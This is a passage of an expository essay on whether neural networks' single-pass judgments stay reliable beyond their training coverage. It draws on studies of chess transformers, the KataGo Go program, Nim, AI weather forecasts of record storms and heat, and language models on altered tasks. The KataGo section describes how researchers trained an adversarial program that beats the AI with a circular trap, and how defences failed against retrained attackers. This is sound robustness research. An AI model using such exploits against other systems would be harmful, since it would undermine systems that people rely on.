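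Training coverage should affect accuracy even when difficulty is held constant. If two sets of cases are equally hard to solve from scratch but only one is familiar from training, a network answering in a single pass should do worse on the unfamiliar set, though its answers may look the same on both. Search or other direct computation should close part of the gap by helping more on the unfamiliar cases. If single-pass accuracy were equal on both sets in repeated tests, that would be strong evidence that the comparison with human intuition is wrong or that such networks routinely learn general procedures. Supporters of the comparison would have to say before testing which networks have learned a general procedure, because otherwise no result could refute the comparison.

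Random errors in the training feedback should slow learning, but more data should largely make up for them. If the errors are systematic, the network should learn them too, and more data from the same source should not help. This last prediction would be wrong if networks reliably recovered the truth from consistently biased feedback without better information from elsewhere.

Machines don't need both validity and adequate practice if a network can succeed when either is missing, and the two aren't enough if a network can fail despite having both. For example, they wouldn't be enough if a program lost to a simple trick in a game with fixed rules, clear results and millions of practice games, unless the trick had hardly ever come up in practice.

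As that last qualification shows, much depends on how coverage is measured, and there is no neutral way to measure it. On an ordinary number line, 100 is far from the range 1 to 4. In a network that works with logarithms, it is only a few steps further along the same straight line. Whether a case is familiar depends partly on which features the network uses, which its builders often don't know. The fairest tests therefore set the gap in advance by removing a known type of case from the training data, then testing the network on it.

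## Controlled tests in chess and Go

Chess and Go almost perfectly meet the two conditions for trusting human intuition, validity and practice. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a definite result. A program can also practise on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. If validity and practice are enough for a machine, its judgment in these games should remain reliable even in strange positions.

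### Chess without search

Strong chess programs normally combine a learned evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search to test how well a program could play by evaluation alone. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. These 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. The network's judgment is amortized, because Stockfish did the searching in advance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

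The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer network from Leela Chess Zero that also plays at grandmaster level without search.

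Learned evaluation can even work well in positions that are hard for search. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can never break, so looking further ahead only shows more moves without progress. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) show a position in which their network found the only drawing move and correctly judged the game to be level.

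Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated only 2,299 against other programs. They offer several possible reasons, including that the two groups of opponents may not be comparable and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes may do more harm against programs. Also, people often resign lost positions while programs play on, which exposes a flaw in the training data. The data gave every forced win the same value of 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost, and the researchers had to let Stockfish pick the move in such positions. The network's input also included only the current board, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. More games of the same kind would not have fixed either problem, because the data would still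 have omitted how quickly a win could be forced and which positions had already occurred.

### Unusual positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used the same data to test coverage directly. They deleted about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens, and then trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move. On ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On the deleted types, about 97% were legal but about 30% matched.

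The network had therefore learned rules that applied well beyond its training, but the quality of its moves suffered more. It is hard to say how much more, because the deleted positions come from later in the game than most and may differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. In puzzles with only one good move, the share of matching moves fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%. On boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks scattered around, however, the network matched Stockfish in just 2% of cases, though it still made legal moves 90% of the time.

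Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess, where many of its opponents were people, its rating was about the same in both, at 1,550 and 1,571. They suggest that the results differ because Stockfish searches for a good move in either game, while people also rely on familiar patterns and openings. If so, the shuffle weakened the human players as well as the network.

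General-purpose language models cope much less well with unfamiliar boards. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested them on 500 common opening positions, 500 reached by random moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. Gemini 3 Flash, on its lowest reasoning setting, proposed illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of these positions, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues trust this result more than the drop in move quality, because the rules are the same in every position but an unfamiliar position may be harder to play well.

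When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, the average damage from its moves fell by 77% on the common positions and 65% on the random placements. The absolute improvement was largest on the random placements, as expected if reasoning makes up for missing experience. But longer reasoning closed only part of the gap. The models are no longer the newest, so the trend across positions matters more than the exact error rates.

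### How an attacker beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes an opponent's group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its network lists promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, and each visit adds roughly one position to those examined.

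Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see or change the numbers inside it. It started by playing random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Once it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

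The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, which leaves KataGo's stones in a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, although KataGo has many chances to save it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

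The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It was not good at Go in general, however, since it lost to human amateurs.

A Go expert on the team then learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

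### Retraining and its limits

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the circular attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged groups by a local method that failed on large ones.

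| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on circular positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more retraining | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more retraining | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
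| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that each defence failed against an attacker trained to beat it. It doesn't show that KataGo got worse between May and December 2023, because the attackers differ from row to row. All these attackers used the circular trap, varying the size of the loop or the stones inside it. A person who understands the trap can easily deal with these variations. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The attacker using it won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

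The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. One new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that protecting a program against a fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

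### Why more search did not fix the error

KataGo's search follows the moves that its network rates as promising. It usually can't play a new position out to the end, so it averages the network's estimate of who is winning there with the estimates for other positions. If the network rates a doomed loop as safe in nearly all these positions, averaging more of them gives the same wrong answer. The search can find the mistake by reaching the capture, but it gives few visits to the moves that lead there if the network rates them as unlikely. Extra visits make finding the mistake more likely, which fits the attacker's decline from 97% to 72%.

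Other kinds of direct computation don't have this problem. Newton's method can recover from a poor first guess because each step uses the original number and doesn't reuse the network or formula that supplied the guess. KataGo's search, by contrast, uses its network again at almost every step.

The same thing can happen without a trained attacker. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a position from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the winning move a probability of 16.5% and another move 35.9%. Leela's search had still not found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a traditional chess engine, whose search depends less on such estimates, would typically find it almost instantly.

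### Whether an attack is a fair test

Someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games could reasonably object that these win rates have little to do with its reliability. Players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Creating the loops takes deliberate effort. Since perfect play in Go is out of reach, every program must have some weakness that a determined opponent could find.

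KataGo also remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, winning both games with a two-stone head start. As the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The win was still a surprise, because KataGo had dominated professionals at the same handicap. Shin played safely for territory instead of setting a trap. The best human player therefore needed a large head start to win by normal play, although someone who knew the trick could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win.

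We also can't infer from the attack results how vulnerable the current program is, because KataGo's training run added a large new network in April 2026, well after both sets of experiments.

The objection is right about how often to expect such failures in normal use, but they can also happen without an attacker. Leela missed its checkmate in a game against another chess program, and the positions that Mészáros and colleagues deleted occur naturally when players promote pawns.

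Zhou and Riis also found a failure in a much simpler game, with no attacker involved. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives the best move. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and chooses a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. Zhou and Riis trained a program on Nim through self-play, using the general method behind KataGo. Its network's accuracy at telling winning from losing positions was about 90% with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with seven.

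Nim has perfect validity if the player can use the whole board, but parts of the board are almost worthless as cues. Changing one counter can reverse the answer, so a network can't start with a rough impression and gradually improve it, as it can in chess. Self-play also gives some wrong feedback, because it labels every position in a won game as winning, even if the player was losing until the opponent made a mistake. The network was small and used at most 100 rounds of search per move, so a larger system might do better. Still, the experiment shows that fixed rules and definite outcomes don't guarantee that a particular learner can find the pattern.

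### Coverage, and who chooses the cases

KataGo's original failure seems to come from a gap in the positions it practiced. It played millions of practice games, but its own moves determined which positions came up. Robin Hogarth's hiring manager, who never saw how low scorers would have done, had a similar problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributed to the failure, because a program explores little against an opponent with the same strength and habits, and both sides can share a mistake that neither punishes.

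Coverage explains less well what happened after retraining. By then KataGo had practised on circular positions, and in the nine-round experiment 18% of its training games were against an attacker that used them. Treating each new variation as a gap in coverage would make the claim impossible to test, because almost any failure could count as a gap. The network seems not to have learned the general idea of a surrounded loop from examples that would have been plenty for a person. Kahneman and Klein allowed for something similar when they said that practice in a valid environment produces skill in people with enough talent. A network likewise needs to be able to learn the relation in question, and Nim shows that we can't assume that it can.

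The games also show that a success rate depends on where the cases come from. The same version of KataGo could beat any human in ordinary play and lose 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. For a spam filter or a fraud detector, the success rate against an adversary is more relevant, because spammers and fraudsters gain by finding cases that the network gets wrong and can keep adapting after its training stops. Weather forecasting has no adversary, but a storm can still be unlike any in the training records.

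## Weather forecasting tests: storms and records missing from the training data

Weather is messier than a board game, but forecasting it nearly meets the same two conditions. The laws of physics don't change, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Some forecasting models simulate the atmosphere and others learn from past weather, so researchers can compare direct computation with amortized judgment on the same storms.

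A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion step by step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the leading one, as a single detailed forecast called HRES and as an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. A learned model is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead. To forecast ten days, it uses each prediction as the input for the next. Most learned models train on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past global weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. The two kinds of forecaster are therefore not fully independent. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that learned models also generally get their starting conditions from physics-based systems.

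On average, the learned models now forecast better. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them, GraphCast and GenCast, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures and the European ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320, respectively. But most of the weather behind those averages resembles weather in the training data. A network's learned rules may hold only near the cases it learned from, whereas the equations of motion apply to record storms as well as ordinary weather.

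### Removing the strongest storms

The cleanest way to find out is to remove a type of storm from the training data and see whether a network can still predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that is cheap enough to train many times. They studied tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons and range from Category 1 to Category 5. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger it is. From the weather of 1979 to 2015, they prepared five training sets:

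- all the data
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means no Category 3 to 5 cyclones anywhere and removes a quarter of the data
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with every major cyclone kept
- the data without major cyclones in the Western Pacific
- the data without major cyclones in the North Atlantic

The researchers trained five networks on each of five training sets and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. A storm counted as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting points.

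Hurricane Lee was one of these storms. In September 2023 its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hectopascals. The networks trained on data that included major cyclones predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts went below 970. The networks trained without major cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly regain strength, and none of their forecasts went below 980.

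The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without major cyclones had some skill for the first day. Then, as the real storm approached 988 hectopascals, their predicted storm almost stopped intensifying. If the forecast began once the storm was strong, they predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. Nothing in the output showed that anything was wrong, so anyone planning an evacuation from these forecasts would have prepared for a much milder storm.

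Networks that lost a random quarter of the training data did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The failing networks also matched the others on ordinary global weather, on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale background winds, which are not rare. The same network could therefore predict where a storm would go but not how strong it would get. An average score over the whole globe would have hidden this difference, which fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise well.

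### Which similarity counts

The training data without major tropical cyclones still included many very low pressures, from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help the networks. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from rising moist air, which releases heat as its water condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature differences between air masses. Lower pressure reliably comes with stronger winds in the tropics, but the link is much looser at higher latitudes, so a rule learned from storms there is a poor guide to a hurricane.

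Removing major cyclones from only one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. Networks trained without major Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for three of them they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without major North Atlantic cyclones also did far better on Atlantic storms than networks trained without any major cyclones. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned patterns that worked in only one ocean.

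A storm's familiarity therefore depended more on whether the training data contained storms that work in the same way than on whether it contained the same pressure or place. This helps with measuring coverage. A list of the lowest pressures in the training data would have wrongly suggested that the networks tested on Category 5 storms could predict them. A map of past hurricanes would also have been misleading, because some networks could predict Western Pacific storms even though the map would have suggested they couldn't.

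Dubai's 2024 rainfall may be a natural example of the same thing. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that GraphCast predicted it well, even though it was unprecedented there. They take this as a sign that learned models may be able to forecast a new event if past extremes in other regions worked in a similar way. This is only one event, and a good forecast doesn't show which past storms the model relied on, but the forecast fits the results for the two oceans.

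A second finding by Sun and colleagues suggests that even the networks that predicted Category 5 storms well relied on examples rather than on physical law. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from the pressure difference almost exactly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this basic physical rule, and networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly as those trained without major cyclones.

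That experiment tested one fairly old model on one type of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the weakness, but they call the wider implications speculative. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a removal experiment with a different outcome. The researchers withheld the 96 storm episodes with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from StormGen, a network that generates rainfall. They then gave it the first rainfall of each withheld storm and set it to produce an extreme storm. Many of the storms it generated were beyond the limit of its training data, but the researchers had told it that an extreme storm was coming, which is a large part of what a forecaster has to work out.

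### Local records

Zhang and colleagues looked for real weather more extreme than anything in the training data, rather than removing events from it. For each grid cell on land and each calendar month, they noted the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then counted the new records set in 2020, and found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. These records are not independent, since a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

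The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all the weather of 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly every range, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller errors for temperature at most ranges. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every range, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The same was true in 2018. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, possibly because they had trained on the same data.

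The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast were loosely capped near the local maximum in the training data. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it only mildly underestimated heat and wind records broken by large margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. If the records were outside the networks' coverage, the conditions for trusting human intuition would lead us to expect this result, and to expect direct computation to help most on unfamiliar cases.

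### How choosing the records affects the result

Testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken rewards a forecaster who always predicts records, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Such a test also makes a good forecast of the average look bad. Suppose a weather pattern leads equally often to a temperature of 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and nothing observable beforehand shows which. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 39. If the old record is also 39, this forecast will be one degree too low when the temperature reaches 40 and three degrees too low when it reaches 42. Its error equals the margin by which the record is broken, although no forecaster with the same information could have a smaller average squared error. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise this kind of error, so their training favours a forecast of 39.

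Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and made several checks. They reported errors on all days as well as on record days. They also drew curves that take false alarms into account, and HRES still did better. Finally, they selected in advance only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This last check avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it leaves out every case in which HRES alone predicted a record, including any false alarms.

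Zhang later worked on a follow-up with other statisticians. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models on records in 2022. The results for heat records, over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, were:

| Model | Observed records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
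|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally scored best, as before, when only the records that occurred were counted. On a score that also penalises false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer ranges. That score isn't neutral either, since it can count a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted one. Which model is better therefore depends on the user. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should prefer HRES's false alarms to Aurora's misses, but a city considering an expensive evacuation might not.

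Averaging can explain why the learned models' errors grew, but not why HRES did better on the same days. A simulation that picked one of the four temperatures in the example at random would also have forecasts averaging 39 degrees on the days that reach 42, and its typical error would be larger than that of a forecaster who always says 39. With heat, HRES may have done better partly because it predicts too many records. But it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records, so there it must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the coming days or a test that favoured it. Biegert and colleagues checked all the forecasts against the European Centre's own analyses, and they say this may slightly favour HRES.

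### Forecasts that give probabilities

A better test uses models that forecast a range of outcomes. In the example above, an ideal model of this kind would give each of the four temperatures a 25% chance, so a record would no longer count against it just for being unlikely. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have the same difficulty with records because they learn from the same history. Two studies from October 2026 tested this.

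Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared the European ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model also known as WeatherNext 2. The comparison covered all land areas in 2022 and forecasts up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. On a standard score that penalises both misses and false alarms, FGN's error three days ahead was 24% lower than the ensemble's. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was above all the ensemble's forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the learned models still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

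The ensemble did poorly because its surface temperature forecasts were too close together and often too cool. After Wessel and colleagues applied a routine statistical correction, the ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records, about the same as the learned models, though its overall scores remained worse. Physics-based models can forecast values beyond the historical maximum, but they approximate processes too small to simulate, and these approximations can be wrong in both ordinary and extreme weather.

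The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models clearly did better against the operational analysis, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. There the learned models missed 50–52% of records and the ensemble missed 62–63%, which supports ranking the learned models higher but makes both look much less impressive.

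Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017, but the version of FGN behind the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on weather through 2021. Its training data may therefore have included temperatures as extreme as some of these records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) report this training period in *Beyond the record* and avoid the problem by defining records against 1979–2021. They tested four probabilistic models, including FGN, on forecasts two to ten days ahead. They also raised the threshold above the old record in steps based on how much the local monthly maximum usually varies from year to year.

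For heat records, the networks' advantage grew as the threshold rose, whereas a ceiling on their predictions should have made it shrink. It grew partly because the European ensemble predicted too many very large records. The networks also did better on cold records at almost every threshold and range. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarse grid, with cells more than 150 kilometres across at the equator, so the wind result is weak evidence about sharp local gusts.

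*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured how fast forecast errors grew as temperatures became more extreme. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, errors hardly grew at all for AIFS, the European Centre's learned model. Errors grew substantially in every model tested during the Texas freeze of the same year. The differences between models depended more on how developers had trained them than on the type of network, which makes a general limit on what networks can predict less plausible.

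### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, they compared FGN and GenCast with the European ensemble by how much probability each assigned to the storm's actual path. On the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, FGN did better than the ensemble about 90% of the time and GenCast 78%. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

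But both learned models made the peak winds too weak, while the European ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. These models had trained on strong cyclones, so the error can't come from missing storms, as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiment. A likelier cause is that ERA5, their training data, itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The models' storms had about the same strength as ERA5's even after further training on better analyses, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the error. A network that learns from records in which every hurricane is too weak gets systematically wrong feedback, and more years of the same records wouldn't correct it.

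Operational forecasts give some support to this explanation. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind also has a hurricane model, trained on 45 years of cyclone records as well as general weather data. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm strength at most ranges, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A week before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica with 185-mile-per-hour winds, when other models disagreed about its path, this model correctly predicted the path and that the storm would reach Category 5 (Michigan Public, 2025). The model differs from FGN and GenCast in other ways, so the cyclone records may not fully explain its success.

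The official figures show a smaller advantage in predicting storm paths. In their *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues at the National Hurricane Center found that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The season had only 13 named storms, but three reached Category 5, the second-highest number on record for a single season.

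The learned models also reproduced the relation between wind and pressure nearly correctly. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure of -0.83 in FGN's forecasts and -0.84 in GenCast's, compared with -0.88 in the European Centre's analyses. So a model can make every cyclone too weak and still have learned how wind varies with pressure.

### What is still in dispute

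Much of the apparent conflict arises because "unprecedented" can mean new to one place or new to the whole training set. The studies of records tested events that were new to a place. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Seville, and a network that has seen many heatwaves elsewhere may need no new knowledge to predict it. Sun and colleagues instead removed a whole kind of event worldwide from the training data. A network could therefore predict local heat records well and still fail on a kind of storm it has never seen.

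Researchers disagree about why the older models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to extrapolate, while Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that a perfect forecast of the average would show the same growth. Newer evidence favours Van Velthoven and colleagues on heat but leaves the question unsettled for wind. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 studies, still concluded that physics-based models are better at forecasting records, but their formal review excluded preprints, so it did not consider the October tests of probabilistic models. They also found that some of the largest and most consistent gains came from combining physics-based and AI models, for example by using a neural network to correct a physics-based forecast.

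None of these studies repeated the experiment of removing major cyclones from the training data with a probabilistic model. Wessel and colleagues say such experiments could show how far forecasts of extremes rely on similar events in training, and that their own results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Until someone runs one, the best controlled evidence about a wholly unfamiliar kind of storm is FourCastNet's failure to forecast it.

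## Experiments on language models: altered tasks, and answers with and without reasoning

Sun and colleagues could remove hurricanes from FourCastNet's training data because they trained the network themselves. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and is then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build the leading models can remove anything from that text, so outside researchers change the test instead. They take a task the model does well, make its details unusual while keeping the logic the same, and measure how much accuracy falls.

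### The same logic under different rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks of this kind, each with a usual version and an altered one. The altered versions included writing code for an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, placing chords on a retuned guitar, and judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions.

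Addition in base 9 is the easiest altered task to follow. In ordinary base 10, 45 + 38 = 83. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, and a 1 in the second column is worth nine. 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 84. This is the method children learn at school, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. A model that falls back on base 10 will answer 83, which doesn't look wrong because it is also a valid number in base 9.

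The model might simply have missed the instruction about the base. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked it much easier questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. (After 38 comes 40.)

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all leading models in 2023. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so they had learned something general. But they did substantially and consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

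Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, and for the same reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday problems of cause and effect. When one word was changed so that a different answer became correct, both made similar errors. People who got a question wrong once were also much more likely to get it wrong again later, so carelessness can't fully explain their mistakes. Lower accuracy on altered tasks is therefore evidence that a model depends on practice, as human experts do, not that it lacks some ability to reason that people always use.

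### Likely and unlikely answers

A familiar task can have an unusual answer. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. In one test, they asked models to decode messages written in a simple cipher. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, so this comparison controls for difficulty better than the comparison with base 9 does.

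In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 a selection of the old tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of common tasks, and o1 nearly closed that gap. It was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, which people seldom ask for.

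Scores that close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. One was sorting words into alphabetical order (common) or reverse alphabetical order (rare). When every word began with *i*, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order. The other task used ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places, which is common online, or by 12, which is not. o1 did equally well on both ciphers when the hidden message was likely, but worse on the shift of 12 when the message was unlikely. Across messages, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

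o1 used more reasoning tokens on problems with unlikely answers in all four tasks the researchers checked. It also used far more on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, though its accuracy was almost the same. The extra reasoning seems to have made up for a lack of practice, as GPT-5's longer reasoning partly did on unfamiliar chess boards.

Favouring likely answers is often useful. Someone decoding a message by hand can guess the end of a half-finished word and will usually be right, because most messages make sense. The same habit leads to mistakes if the message is a password, which may not contain real words.

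### A medical exam without the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the answers instead of the rules. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam for language models, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, this replaced the option to reassure the patient. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68.

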